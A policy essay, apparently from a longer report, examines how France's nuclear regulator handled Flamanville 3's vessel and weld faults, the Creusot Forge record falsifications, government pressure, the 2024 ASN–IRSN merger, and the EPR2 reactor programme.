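A rough calculation gives the value of the delayed electricity. Suppose that the reactor, with a capacity of about 1,650 MW, ran three-quarters of the time and sold its output for €40 per MWh. It would then earn

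1,650 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.75 × €40 per MWh ≈ €434 million a year

Starting the reactor at the end of 2022 instead of in 2020 would postpone at least two years of these sales, or about €870 million. That is about 87 times the largest administrative fine on a nuclear operator. EDF may recover part of this revenue by running the reactor later into the century, but it had to pay for the repairs and finance its construction costs for longer.

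Bernard Doroszczuk, the ASN's chairman from November 2018, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the 2019 position had led to a large repair programme and a considerable delay (Assemblée nationale). The welds covered by that position did not cause all of the delay. In 2018 EDF found defects in other welds of the steam system, even though the contractors had declared each one compliant, according to EDF's *The Group, its strategy and activities*.

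The government gave EDF more time to finish the reactor but did not spare it the weld repairs. In March 2017 it had already extended the legal deadline for building the reactor from ten years to thirteen, and EDF later obtained a further extension for the repairs. Associations challenged both extensions in court and lost. In the later case, the judges reasoned that repairing the welds would not modify the reactor, so EDF needed no new permission (Conseil d’État's *Flamanville EPR reactor*).

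### The head's moving deadline

The delay created a new problem with the vessel. When the ASN set the December 2024 deadline for replacing the head, EDF expected to start the reactor in October 2019. By 2023 it expected to start in early 2024, so it would have had to interrupt the first period of operation to replace the head. Framatome asked the ASN to postpone the deadline.

The ASN agreed in May 2023. *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) changed the deadline from a fixed date to the outage for the first full inspection of the main cooling circuit. The old head would operate for about 18 months, compared with the roughly four years the ASN had accepted in 2018. Avoiding an extra shutdown would also reduce risks and workers' exposure to radiation.

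EDF could have avoided the problem by fitting a new head before the reactor started. The ASN noted that this would delay start-up by about a year. Replacing the head after start-up would expose workers to an additional collective dose of 200 person-millisieverts, equivalent to 200 people receiving one millisievert each, and would turn the old head into radioactive waste. The ASN judged both drawbacks acceptable, but told EDF to reconsider the timing if there was another long delay.

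This was a reasonable decision on safety grounds, because the danger depends on how long the head is in use, not on the calendar date. But it also shows how a regulator's concessions to work already done can widen. In 2018 the ASN's main reason for the exemption was that the bottom would be difficult to replace. In 2023 it let EDF start the reactor with a head it knew EDF could replace, partly because of the cost of another year's delay.

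The ASN (2024) authorised the reactor's commissioning on 7 May 2024 and its first chain reaction on 2 September. EDF connected it to the grid in December 2024, 12 years late, and it reached full power on 14 December 2025, according to Enerdata's *1.65 GW Flamanville reactor achieves full output for first time (France)* (2025).

The new head arrived in June 2026. EDF (2026) scheduled the first full inspection to begin on 26 September 2026 and last about 350 days. Shortly before that date, Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) confirmed that EDF would replace the head and carry out thousands of other tasks during the outage. If the work goes to plan, the reactor will restart in September 2027. The old head will have served for about two years after the first chain reaction, six months longer than the ASN expected in 2023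 but well short of the original four years.

### Firmness or surrender

Olivier Gupta, the ASN's director general, complained to members of Parliament that people with different views of nuclear power interpret its decisions in their own ways (Assemblée nationale). The ASN's decisions on Flamanville 3 can be interpreted in at least two ways.

| | Vessel | Steam-pipe welds |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | January 2014 | June 2014 to February 2016 |
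| ASN learned of the fault | End of 2014 | January 2017 |
| What the companies wanted | To use the vessel as it was | To keep the welds, then to repair them in 2024 |
| Expert committee | Strong enough, with two dissents | Repair them or give up break preclusion |
| ASN's decision | Use allowed, with inspections and a new head | Repair before start-up |

On the favourable interpretation, the ASN followed the evidence in both cases. Areva could show that the vessel's steel was strong enough, but EDF could not show the same for the welds. The ASN then imposed years of delay on a reactor the state badly wanted, and made EDF replace the vessel head almost as soon as the reactor was working properly. A captured regulator could easily have justified accepting EDF's offer to repair the welds in 2024, since the work would still have been done eventually.

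The unfavourable interpretation is that the ASN was firm only when the project could survive a refusal. Refusing the welds meant delay, because EDF had admitted that it could repair them by 2022. Refusing the vessel might have meant removing the largest component from a nearly finished building, and perhaps abandoning the reactor. It would also have disrupted the rescue of Areva, which was over by the time the ASN ruled on the welds.

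The record is not enough to fully decide between these interpretations, because the vessel passed its tests. The ASN's independence would have faced its hardest challenge if the vessel had failed. The weld decision is strong evidence that the ASN could impose heavy costs on a state-owned firm against its wishes. Given the quality of the tests, the vessel decision is weaker evidence that the ASN gave in than critics suggest, but it shows that the companies' haste limited the options the ASN was willing to consider.

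Any builder, state-owned or private, could create this problem by installing a part before testing it, and a private one might be even more desperate to avoid starting again. But the state's involvement meant that more was at stake, because one judgement about steel affected a reactor, a corporate rescue and a merger between two firms the state controlled.

The regulator can reduce the problem by making decisions earlier. For the next generation of French reactors, the EPR 2, the ASNR reviewed the design of the main components before manufacturers began making them, and it has cited the lessons of Flamanville when inspecting their suppliers. Design reviews would not be enough, though, since both faults at Flamanville arose during manufacture. The regulator would also have to forbid installation until a part had passed its tests, and require the operator to report a failed test at once. Either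 rule would have delayed EDF in 2014 or 2015, when the ASN could still have refused the parts without threatening the whole project.

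## Whether the regulator can know enough to disagree

A regulator can justify rejecting a part or a safety case only if it can tell that something is wrong with it. EDF takes the measurements in its reactors, prepares the safety studies and usually finds the faults. If the regulator can't check this work, it must either accept what EDF tells it, which leaves the decision to EDF, or refuse without being able to explain why to a court or a minister.

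State ownership makes it more important for the regulator to do its own analysis. Ministers probably learn much of what they know about reactors from EDF, which the state owns, so without that analysis the government would hear only the company's account.

The regulator relies on the operator even for routine reporting. EDF's database records about 10,000 incidents a year, of which some 500 meet the regulator's criteria for reporting, according to a 2023 report by Parliament's technology assessment office (Assemblée nationale). Inspections don't remove this dependence. As of 2011, inspectors carried out about 1,000 a year at 150 large installations, while EDF had some 20,000 nuclear staff and as many subcontractors, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. André-Claude Lacoste* (2011). Lacoste admitted that inspectors could rarely check everything.

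### From EDF's file to the commissioners

France set up a nuclear inspection service in 1973 with three engineers. They relied on the CEA, which itself ran nuclear installations, for technical analysis. The state moved the safety experts into a fully separate body, the IRSN, only in 2002.

From then until the end of 2024, an important file typically went through five stages:

1. EDF proposed something, such as a repair, and sent the regulator its technical case.
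2. The regulator's staff decided which questions needed more analysis and put them to the IRSN.
3. IRSN engineers examined EDF's reasoning, sometimes repeated its calculations with their own software, and wrote an opinion.
4. On the most sensitive files, a standing group of outside experts studied the analysis and sent its own advice to the regulator's director general.
5. The regulator weighed all this advice, and from 2006 the ASN's commissioners took the main decisions.

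In 2023 the IRSN gave the ASN 183 opinions and the standing groups held 26 full meetings, so most files probably never went to a group. The ASN also handled many files without the IRSN. It had its own specialists in pressure equipment, and its staff were examining about 30 of the 40 safety reviews in progress in 2023 on their own, according to the Assemblée nationale.

The seven standing groups included academics, members of associations, foreign experts and employees of the operators. The operators' employees know the plants well but may find it hard to criticise their employer. All members had to declare their interests, but the ASN published only the declarations of radiation protection experts, so outsiders couldn't check those of the reactor group.

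The response to the stress corrosion cracks found in EDF's pipes in October 2021 shows how the stages worked. In February 2022 EDF gave the ASN its explanation of the cracks and a new ultrasonic method for detecting them. The IRSN was cautious about the method. EDF also argued that a reactor would stay within its safety limits even if two emergency cooling pipes broke completely. The IRSN tested this claim with its own software and agreed, and the ASN accepted EDF's strategy in late July. In October the standing group urged caution about EDF's estimate of how fast the cracks grew. The ASN later made EDF revise its inspection plan for 2023–2025 before approving it.

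The regulator could therefore check EDF's most important claim independently. But EDF had found the cracks, explained them and developed the method for detecting more. Independent experts can test an operator's answer more easily than notice a problem that nobody has reported.

### People and money

The table shows the resources of the two bodies in 2023, their last full year before Parliament voted to merge them. The IRSN's budget figures come from the ASN.

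| | ASN | IRSN |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 521 | 1,783 |
| Total budget | €71.6 million | €298 million |
| Staff time spent supporting the ASN | – | 430 full-time posts |
| Money spent supporting the ASN | – | €85.1 million, of which operators paid €41.4 million |

The ASN could thus draw on about 950 people, including its own staff, who also had to cover hospitals, transport and waste. That is few beside EDF's nuclear workforce, though most of those employees run and maintain plants and don't write safety studies. It is many by the standards of other industries. A ministry official told the 2018 parliamentary inquiry that France had about 500 people for 130 nuclear installations and 1,300 inspectors for 40,000 other hazardous sites (Christophe and Pompili, 2018, *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires*).

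The same inquiry put the IRSN's spending on support for the ASN at €85 million in 2017, almost the same as in 2023. Prices rose considerably over those years, so the money bought less analysis. The IRSN had to use some of its reserves to cover higher wages and running costs.

At the end of 2025 the merged authority had 2,126 staff, 367 of them inspectors, according to ASNR (2026). ASNR (2025) told a local audience that its budget that year was €380 million, including its own earnings. The state then planned to cut about €30 million from the €135 million it had allotted for costs other than staff. In ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), the commissioners asked for a return to the 2025 level and warned that the cuts would fall heavily on research. Their warning deserves attention, even though regulators always want more money, because the IRSN relied on its own software and years of research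 on stress corrosion to test EDF's claim about broken pipes in 2022. A regulator that stops doing research will gradually lose the ability to find mistakes in the files EDF sends it.

### Publishing the advice

In 2011 a deputy complained to Lacoste that the public often learned of the ASN's decisions without learning the reasons. Lacoste promised to start publishing the IRSN's opinion alongside the decision it supported. A law of August 2015 then made publishing these opinions a general principle.

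Once both documents were public, anyone could see when the ASN had gone against its experts. It remained free to do so, and Parliament's technology assessment office defended this freedom because decisions must also take account of the law and other matters outside the experts' field. With the Flamanville vessel, the ASN was stricter about the head than its expert committee had advised. If it had been more lenient, critics could have used the published advice to challenge it. Publication also made it harder for a minister to press the ASN quietly, since a sudden departure from the technical advice would have needed a public explanation.

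The ASN also published the letters it sent operators after inspections, and by the end of 2023 its website held 30,022 of them. Marie-Pierre Comets, who chaired the national committee on nuclear transparency, told the 2018 inquiry that too much information leaves people less informed. The letters are useful mainly to journalists, local committees and associations that know what to look for.

The experts and the commissioners have belonged to the same authority, the ASNR, since 2025. The ASNR still publishes expert opinions, but its staff could now settle a disagreement before anyone writes an opinion, and the public would then have nothing to compare with the decision.

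### Fifty years of bad records

This analysis assumes that the records were kept honestly. At Creusot Forge, the Areva plant that made the domes of the Flamanville vessel, many records were unreliable, and none of the inspectors or expert advisers had noticed.

After the fault in the vessel, the ASN pushed Areva to review the quality of the forge's work. Areva's first review began in April 2015 and went back only to 2010. The ASN (2016) judged it superficial and told Areva to go back to at least 2004, when the forge made the first parts for the EPR. On 25 April 2016, Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which seemed to be in service in French nuclear plants. The files contained inconsistencies, alterations and omissions, some of them in test results.

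Areva had bought the forge in 2006, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it did not start these practices. But Areva, its customer EDF and the regulator all missed them for another decade. An outside audit that Areva ordered in 2015 found recurring quality problems, De Clercq reported for Reuters, and French judicial authorities were investigating suspected falsification. Although the ASN made a habit of publishing, the public learned of the audit because an anti-nuclear group, Sortir du nucléaire, obtained it from the ASN through a freedom of information request.

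The ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* counted 87 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors and 20 affecting equipment for Flamanville 3. EDF concluded that none of those in its operating reactors mattered for safety. The ASN and the IRSN did their own analysis, starting with the 23 most serious cases, and agreed with EDF on 21. The other two involved steam generators at Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 2. They were still studying the one at Bugey 4, but the ASN suspended the test certificate for the one at Fessenheim 2, which kept the reactor shut. The regulator was therefore able to disagree with EDF once it had the files.

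The ASN's weakness was in detecting fraud. Roland Desbordes of CRIIRAD told the 2018 inquiry that the ASN didn't check parts itself but checked that somebody else had. This exaggerates if applied to all the ASN's work, but it explains the failure at the forge quite well. An inspector who compares a test certificate with the rules will approve a false certificate if the forger knows the rules. More IRSN engineers would not necessarily have helped, since they would have done careful calculations with the wrong numbers. To catch this kind of fraud, somebody has to test the steel independently or compare the certificate with the workshop's own notes.

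The French method of regulation may have made the problem worse. Parliament's technology assessment office praised it as an exchange of doubts, in which operators trust the regulator enough to admit their worries. This seems to have worked with EDF's engineers over stress corrosion, but it offers little protection against a supplier that hides its doubts from its own customers.

After the discovery, the regulator used its control over restarts to get the files checked. According to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017), EDF had to review every file for parts forged at Le Creusot and submit the results at least two months before each reactor's planned restart after refuelling. The reviews for the first twelve reactors found 601 deviations from technical, contractual or legal requirements. Many may have been trivial, and the figure isn't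 comparable with the earlier count of irregularities. ASN also extended the review to cast parts and to important equipment outside the nuclear part of the plant.

The ASN also adapted its own checks to the risk of fraud. By February 2018 it had begun about ten inspections that looked for it. Pierre-Franck Chevet, then its chairman, wanted about fifteen more people over two or three years and had received two posts for 2018. The ASN was trying to fill them with recruits from the consumer fraud office and the gendarmerie, a police force. This was sensible because the ASN had plenty of engineers but few people with experience of investigating fraud.

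### The same schools

Many of the officials who regulate French industry, and many of the managers they regulate, belong to the Corps des mines, a small group of senior state engineers recruited largely from the École polytechnique. Lacoste was a member, as was Anne Lauvergeon, who ran Areva from 2001 to 2011.

The corps gave French nuclear regulation much of its early competence. The three engineers of 1973 came from it and brought methods it already used for boilers and other pressure equipment, including the inspection every ten years. The ASN later had its strongest in-house expertise in pressure equipment, and companies found some of its decisions in that field harsh, according to the Assemblée nationale.

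Even the industry had little recent construction experience. In 2011 Lacoste said that France had gone so long without building a reactor that EDF had lost the ability to manage a construction site, and that the regulator had to relearn how to supervise one.

Critics see the shared background of officials and managers as a source of regulatory capture. The journalist Thierry Gadault told the 2018 inquiry that the regulators came from the same schools as the heads of EDF and Areva and so shared their reflexes. Arnaud Schwartz, of the association France Nature Environnement, argued that officials in that milieu censor themselves without being pressured. Neither gave the inquiry an example of a personal connection changing a decision, though self-censorship would rarely leave such evidence.

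The shutdown at Tricastin and the refusal of the Flamanville welds show that the regulator's officials could impose large losses on EDF whatever their schooling. A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions they think to ask. Dependence on suppliers' paperwork is a better explanation than the officials' ties to the Corps des mines for their failure to notice altered records at the Le Creusot forge. Engineers who respect a famous forge may not imagine that it alters its records, but foreign regulators apparently hadn't noticed either, and they joined an inspection of the forge only in late 2016.

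People also moved between the regulator and its expert body. According to the Assemblée nationale, the IRSN's last director general, who took over in 2016, had earlier been director general of the ASN. In 2012, the national audit office described "permanent tension" between the two bodies. It noted improvements in 2018 and 2021, but shared careers were not necessarily the reason.

The ASNR's ethics commission first met in December 2025. Its seven members can review a staff member's planned move to a private company or a commercial public one, but only if the authority's management has serious doubts and asks them to. Its predecessor, an ethics adviser, gave 21 opinions on staff members' next jobs in 2025. The commission may prevent obvious conflicts of interest, but ethics rules can't change where people studied.

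The 2018 inquiry recommended bringing in more experts from outside the official bodies, and paying them. Bernard Laponche of Global Chance had pointed out that unpaid work attracts only a few activists and pensioners.

### Gravelines, 2026

EDF wants to build two EPR 2 reactors at Gravelines, on the north coast, where it already operates six older reactors. In October 2026 the ASNR invited bids from independent firms to assess EDF's environmental impact study, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026).

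The authority has more than 2,000 staff but evidently still needs outside help with some files. It may lack particular skills, or it may be short of time, since EDF is pursuing an ambitious timetable for its new reactors. Either way, buying a second opinion is better than relying on EDF's. But it is hard to find a firm that is both competent and independent, because consultants who know nuclear sites well are likely to want work from EDF too.

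In November the ASNR challenged EDF's proposal for a new way to strengthen the ground under the reactors, asking in its documents for better proof of how well it would perform, according to Boursorama's *EPR2 à Gravelines* (2026). It was right to ask now, because the ground is hard to replace once a reactor is finished.

However, the government had already issued a decree on 20 August authorising EDF to prepare the site (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). The decree doesn't permit the reactors themselves, but it lets EDF start spending on the site before the ASNR has accepted its method. This creates some risk that the regulator will face another fait accompli like the one at Flamanville.

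## How a government can press or reorganise its regulator

The 2006 law freed France's nuclear regulator from government orders and made its commissioners hard to remove. Ministers could still criticise the regulator in public, choose a more sympathetic chair at the next vacancy, cut its budget or ask Parliament to change the law. All of these actions are legal, and a government may have good reasons for each, so outsiders find it hard to tell when a government is using them to put pressure on its regulator.

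### The lost contract in Abu Dhabi

In 2009 Abu Dhabi chose a Korean group led by the electricity company KEPCO to build its first four reactors, over a French group offering the EPR, the design EDF was building at Flamanville. François Roussely, the former head of EDF, told deputies the following year that the French offer had cost 50% more (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 83*, 2010). He had by then written a report for the President on the future of the industry.

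Roussely gave the deputies a long list of the industry's own failings. China had preferred an American reactor to the EPR in early 2005, and nobody in Paris had reacted. The EPRs in Finland and Normandy looked likely to cost twice as much as planned and take twice as long. The availability of EDF's existing reactors had fallen from 83–84% to 76–78% in two years, and he said each percentage point was worth about €200 million in profit. He also said that Abu Dhabi had wanted a plant like Flamanville with EDF running it, but that EDF declined and the French side offered a different arrangement.

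Safety features also added to the price. German engineers had worried about fighter jets crashing into a reactor, so the designers strengthened the dome. After Chernobyl they added a basin to catch a melted core, and after the attacks of September 2001 they had to consider airliners too. Roussely called these concerns legitimate but doubted that every customer would insist on the same protection. He didn't say how much of the 50% the safety features explained. KEPCO was also building one reactor after another, as EDF had done thirty years earlier, which lowered its costs regardless of its safety standards.

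Meanwhile the regulator, the ASN, made public statements that didn't help French exports. It said that "two-speed" nuclear safety, with weaker standards in some countries than in others, was unacceptable, and that a country new to nuclear power needed ten to fifteen years before it could think of building a plant. Roussely complained to the deputies about "inopportune" statements made while the government was presenting French products in the Gulf.

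The argument about two-speed safety had practical consequences because EDF was considering a partnership with a Chinese company that sold the CPR-1000, an older and simpler design with fewer backup safety circuits than the EPR. Roussely defended the idea, saying that the CPR-1000 was not dangerous and was much more modern than EDF's comparable reactors in France. That comparison was reasonable for a country that already had such reactors, but the ASN wanted new reactors to meet a higher standard than old ones, whether they were built in France or abroad.

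### A "modus vivendi" with the regulator

In his June 2010 report, Roussely wrote that endless growth in safety requirements could not be the only reasonable approach. He proposed a working group, under the state's responsibility, to reconcile safety requirements with economic constraints. He also wanted the state to define a balanced "modus vivendi" with the ASN and reaffirm its own sovereign role, which it "should not abandon to an independent authority". One of his fifteen main recommendations was to "re-examine and reaffirm" the mission that the 2006 law had given the ASN.

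Other proposals concerned what the regulator said and how it worked with EDF. Roussely wanted to prevent events of "very limited" importance from casting suspicion on a whole technology, and noted that the ASN's mission did not include taking part in export bids. He asked EDF and the ASN to find ways to meet the regulator's demands with shorter reactor shutdowns. The IRSN, the ASN's technical adviser, would have played a small part in selling reactors by compiling France's safety rules for French companies to cite in bids abroad.

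Some of this was defensible. Roussely argued that the level of risk a society accepts is a question for politicians, and he reported that the experts he heard unanimously rejected cheap reactors with weaker safety. But the 2006 law already left the general safety rules to ministers, so the state had kept its say over acceptable risk. The main things left for it to take back from the ASN were decisions about particular installations and the freedom to comment on them.

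In *Nucléaire : Sacrifier la sûreté au profit de la rentabilité* (2010), Greenpeace France interpreted the report as a plan to weaken the ASN in favour of the state. It pointed out that a 2009 European directive required regulators to be independent of anyone promoting nuclear energy, and that the state was the main shareholder of both EDF and Areva. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, and "modus vivendi" could have a milder meaning, but its objection about ownership is still a good one. A government can reasonably set the balance between cost and safety for companies it doesn't own, but when it owns them, it also gains financially from choosing lower cost.

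Roussely was more specific before the deputies, when Frédérique Massat asked him whether the ASN had too much power. He replied that the American regulator had kept adding requirements, some justified and some not, until the companies were in difficulty. Congress, "in its great wisdom", had then passed legislation to restore the balance, he said. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because the French state owned most of EDF, while Congress had little money of its own at stake in an industry whose operators were mostly private.

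François Brottes, an opposition deputy, saw the same conflict of interest. He called the state "schizophrenic" about nuclear power because it was so keen on the billions it expected from the industry each year that it "forgot" to mention certain things about safety. He said this had been true under governments of the right and the left.

### Lacoste's replies

According to the Assemblée nationale, deputies put Roussely's criticisms to André-Claude Lacoste, the ASN's chairman, on 2 February 2011. One deputy, Massat, also quoted a minister who had reportedly said that the ASN was overstepping its role by opposing exports of any reactor except the EPR, and that it should approve files and leave nuclear policy alone. Another deputy said that Henri Proglio, the head of state-owned EDF, had suggested a week earlier that French safety rules were too strict.

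Lacoste replied that the ASN had no power to forbid exports and did not want that power. But if France supported the sale of a reactor that fell short of French standards, he said, the buyer's regulator would probably ask the ASN about it, and the ASN would answer that nobody could build such a reactor in France.

A minister could hardly have asked him to say anything else, since that would have meant misleading a foreign regulator. But the minister had a point about the effect. A country buying its first reactor might well hesitate over one that the seller's own regulator would refuse at home, so the ASN had influence over export policy even without a formal veto.

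Lacoste also rejected the idea that safety requirements had gone far enough. Roussely wanted the state to support running existing reactors for 60 years "at constant safety". Lacoste said that EDF had designed them for 40 years and would have to invest heavily to run them longer. He said the ASN would compare them with the EPR and ask EDF to bring them as close to the EPR's safety level as was reasonable and economically possible. He expected the discussions with EDF to be tough.

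Money was part of this disagreement. A reactor that has already paid for itself is very profitable in its extra years, and Lacoste wanted EDF to spend much of that profit on safety. The state, as EDF's owner, could expect some of it as dividends, so every improvement the ASN required would leave the state with less.

Lacoste and Roussely were closer on simplifying the EPR than their public statements suggested. Roussely wanted EDF and Areva to work with the ASN to simplify the design "at equal safety". Lacoste said the ASN was open to simpler or cheaper methods that achieved the same objectives. They would probably have disagreed about who should judge whether the safety was equal.

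Lacoste also had support abroad. The heads of seventeen European regulators had unanimously agreed on safety objectives for new reactors, set close to the EPR's level. He hoped that European leaders would endorse the objectives at a summit two days later. The agreement made it harder for anyone in Paris to dismiss the ASN's standards as peculiar to France. It could also help French companies, because their competitors would have to meet similar standards in Europe.

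Lacoste, the ASN's chairman, also had support in Parliament. Brottes told him that the Socialist group thought his work excellent, and recalled that a left-wing government had prepared the ASN's independent status and a right-wing one had passed it. A minister who wanted to reduce the ASN's powers by law would have had to overcome this support. But Lacoste had seen only the public summary of Roussely's report and had attended no meetings about how to follow it up, so if ministers were discussing the ASN's mission, they were evidently doing so without him.

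### After Fukushima

The government's first decisions on the report concerned the industry. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 9714*, the President's nuclear policy council decided in July 2010 that EDF and Areva would form a partnership and EDF would lead export projects when customers needed it to. The council also confirmed the EPR as France's main product and planned to add a smaller reactor. The President asked for proposals on coordination within the state, working conditions, research and staffing.

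The government listed these steps in a written answer to a deputy on 22 February 2011, and a review of the ASN's mission was not among them. The answer also described the EPR's excellent safety as a competitive advantage, a view much closer to Lacoste's than to the complaints about excessive requirements.

The Fukushima accident began seventeen days later. It made any attack on a safety regulator much harder to defend, but the government had apparently already lost interest in this one. Over the next few years, the law added fines to the available penalties, and the ASN's new demands after the accident led to the shutdown of Tricastin in 2017. EDF took over Areva's reactor business that year. Supporters of national champions might have wanted this, but the immediate reason was Areva's losses.

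The ASN therefore survived this round of public criticism with its powers intact. It may have been lucky in its timing, since the accident in Japan proved its point about safety. Criticism can also affect a regulator without changing the law, for example by making it more careful about what it says when ministers are trying to sell something. Lacoste showed no sign of this, at least in February 2011.

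### Appointments and budgets

A French President can change the regulator's leadership only when a seat becomes vacant. When ministers were complaining about Lacoste, the next appointment of a chair was still well over a year away. He could not have a second term, so ministers could not offer him one in exchange for silence. The appointment power is therefore slow, but difficult to challenge, because it is hard to prove that a President chose a qualified candidate for being less likely to cause trouble.

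The power to propose a regulator's head matters more when the government is also reorganising the regulator. Bernard Doroszczuk became the ASN's chairman in November 2018, and the merger did not cut short his six-year term, which was due to end just before the merged authority opened in January 2025. But the government that had designed the new authority could still propose its first head, Pierre-Marie Abadie. A new chair with no stake in the old arrangement is probably less inclined to criticise the change.

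Budget cuts can take effect sooner. In November 2010, five months after Roussely's report, Massat told Lacoste of a plan to cut the IRSN's state funding by 12%. As Massat described it, companies such as EDF and Areva would make up the difference by paying a flat charge for each file. The state eventually adopted a compulsory contribution, which Lacoste compared to a tax voted by Parliament. This was better because, under a charge per file, the IRSN would have earned more when EDF sent it more work, and EDF would have had a reason to dispute whether each study was necessary.

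Nothing in the deputies' exchange with Lacoste suggests that the cut was a punishment, and the IRSN got the money back. The ASNR protested against another cut in 2026, when the state had many other reasons to save money. A government that only wanted to balance its accounts would have made much the same cuts as one that wanted a weaker regulator.

Cutting the regulator's budget is a poor way to rescue a particular reactor, because the regulator can still refuse to let it start. The cuts weaken later reviews, when the regulator has fewer experts and less research to draw on. This delay may make cuts more tempting to a government with a decades-long building programme, since the people responsible will have left office before anyone notices the effect.

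### Merging the regulator with its experts

At the 2011 hearing, Brottes had understood that Lacoste wanted to bring the IRSN inside the ASN, and warned that not all deputies agreed. Lacoste replied that the two bodies had some friction but worked well together. He thought it better to carry on than to start reforming.

The government took the opposite view in February 2023, a year after President Emmanuel Macron announced a revival of nuclear power. It tried to move the IRSN's experts into the ASN through a bill on building reactors faster that was already before Parliament. Deputies rejected the change in March. The government did not have an absolute majority, which made defeat more likely. It then introduced a separate bill, and Parliament passed the merger in the law of 21 May 2024. Although the law concerns safety regulators, it is meant to help meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear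 industry, according to its full title.

The government gave three main reasons. The ASN could decide faster if it didn't have to send questions to another body and wait for a formal opinion. The two bodies were also recruiting from the same small pool of specialists. And the nuclear revival would bring far more work, since new reactors had to be examined while old ones were being reviewed for longer operation.

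The argument about skills is the most convincing of these, because a country with too few nuclear engineers has good reason not to make two public bodies compete for them. The argument about speed is weaker, judging by the largest delays of the previous decade. At Flamanville, the problems with the welds took years to resolve because EDF told the regulator late and then resisted repairing them. At Tricastin, the reactors waited about five weeks after EDF had finished the embankment while the ASN and the IRSN checked the work, so even a faster merged body would have saved EDF only a few weeks.

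IRSN staff, some outside experts and opponents of nuclear power objected that the merger would put technical advice under the control of the people who took the decisions. An expert who works for the regulator may avoid writing an opinion that would embarrass it. Critics also feared that a reorganisation would distract staff and drive some away just as the workload was increasing.

Supporters could reply that the American nuclear regulator also employs its own experts. Parliament's technology assessment office recommended a single independent authority in 2023, which made the plan harder to dismiss as an energy ministry scheme. Opponents of the merger also tended to overlook that it gave the experts legal protection from the government that owned EDF. Ministries supervised the experts' former public institute, the IRSN, but not the ASN. In moving to the ASNR, however, the experts lost their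 independence from the regulator.

Whether the experts should sit inside the authority or in a separate body depends on where the pressure comes from. If ministers are likely to press the experts directly, the experts are better off inside an independent authority. If ministers are more likely to influence the authority's leaders, for example through appointments, a separate expert body is more useful because it can publish a view the leaders would rather not hear. The second danger seems greater in France, where the President appoints most of the commissioners.

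Two years is a short time to judge the merger's results. At the end of 2025 the merged authority had about 8% fewer staff than the ASN and the IRSN had together in 2023. This doesn't show how many people resigned, since the law also moved some of the IRSN's work, including its expertise on defence sites, to other bodies. The merger was supposed to ease a shortage of skills, but in October 2026 the authority still wanted outside help with EDF's Gravelines study, according to La Lettre.

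In November 2026 the ASNR opened a facility at Cadarache, in the south of France, to study passive safety systems, which rely more on natural forces such as gravity than on pumps. It wants to use the results in its own assessments of small and innovative reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026). Such a project takes years to prepare, so the IRSN probably deserves most of the credit, but the merged authority finished it despite the pressure on its research budget.

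### Fourteen new reactors

The revival that the merger was meant to serve is close to its first large financial commitment. EDF plans to build six EPR 2 reactors, a successor to the EPR, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey, and hopes to complete them between 2038 and 2043. The estimated cost rose from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion in 2023 and is now €72.8 billion in 2020 euros (about €100 billion in current money), according to LCP's *Stratégique pour le pays*. The latest estimate is 41% above the first.

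On 8 December 2026 EDF's board had still not taken the final investment decision, which was due by the end of the year. The nuclear policy council, which Macron chairs, met that day and noted that the EPR2 programme's industrial readiness was satisfactory. Hervé Guillou, the former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group, had delivered a review of the project in October that *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) described as broadly favourable. The European Commission had agreed in principle to the state aid. The President's office said that "all the necessary elements" were in place for EDF's board to decide, according to *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

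Those elements were mostly financial and industrial. In November the ASNR was still questioning EDF's plans for the ground at Gravelines. Euronews' *EDF authorised to prepare site for two new nuclear reactors at Gravelines* (2026) reported that the state had let EDF start preparing the site before the investment decision. EDF will still need the regulator's permission to start each reactor, more than a decade from now.

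The council also launched a second phase of eight more reactors, chose four sites for them and asked EDF to study a third phase. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire objected in *8 nouveaux réacteurs EPR2* that it made no sense to announce these plans before the decision on the first six. The announcement commits nobody legally, since EDF doesn't expect to decide on the second phase until 2030. But the order also matters for safety, because mayors, suppliers and EDF's staff will start to plan around the new reactors and will be disappointed if the regulator finds a serious fault in the design.

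EDF also has to look for savings of 20% to 30% on the second phase. At the current estimate of about €12.1 billion for each of the first six reactors, eight more would cost €97 billion, so the target is worth €19 billion to €29 billion. The council expects the savings to come from building many reactors of the same design, and it made the request to EDF, not to the ASNR. It also said that the chosen sites would allow safe operation throughout the reactors' lives, taking climate change into account. None of this resembles the open complaints about safety requirements in 2010.

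The savings could still put pressure on the ASNR, because they depend on keeping the design unchanged. If the regulator demands a modification after EDF has built the first pair, EDF must either change all the later reactors or lose some of the benefit of repetition. Roussely had already complained that EPRs were becoming prototypes, each adapted to a different country's regulator. Changes will cost least now, while the reactors exist only on paper. The ASNR will find it harder to demand them with every pair that EDF finishes, and a fault discovered late could affect fourteen reactors.

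Bador-Fritche (2026) reported in *« C'est le choix de la souveraineté »* that Macron presented the programme as "the choice of sovereignty". Joël Barre, the official who coordinates it for the state, told deputies on 2 December that it would provide "sovereign" electricity without carbon emissions and at a competitive price. Such language makes a delay sound worse than a commercial setback. A regulator that refuses to let an EPR 2 start may have to answer the charge that it is making France dependent on others, as well as explain what is wrong with the reactor.

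Parliament will soon have another chance to change the rules, through a government bill containing various provisions on nuclear energy. The government has published its legal adviser's opinion on the bill, the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions*. According to World Nuclear News, one aim of the bill is to secure Orano's programme to modernise its fuel plants at La Hague, whose first phase is due by 2040. That aim is legitimate, but in 2023 the government used a bill about building reactors to try to reorganise the nuclear regulator, so deputies have good reason to check any amendments carefully.

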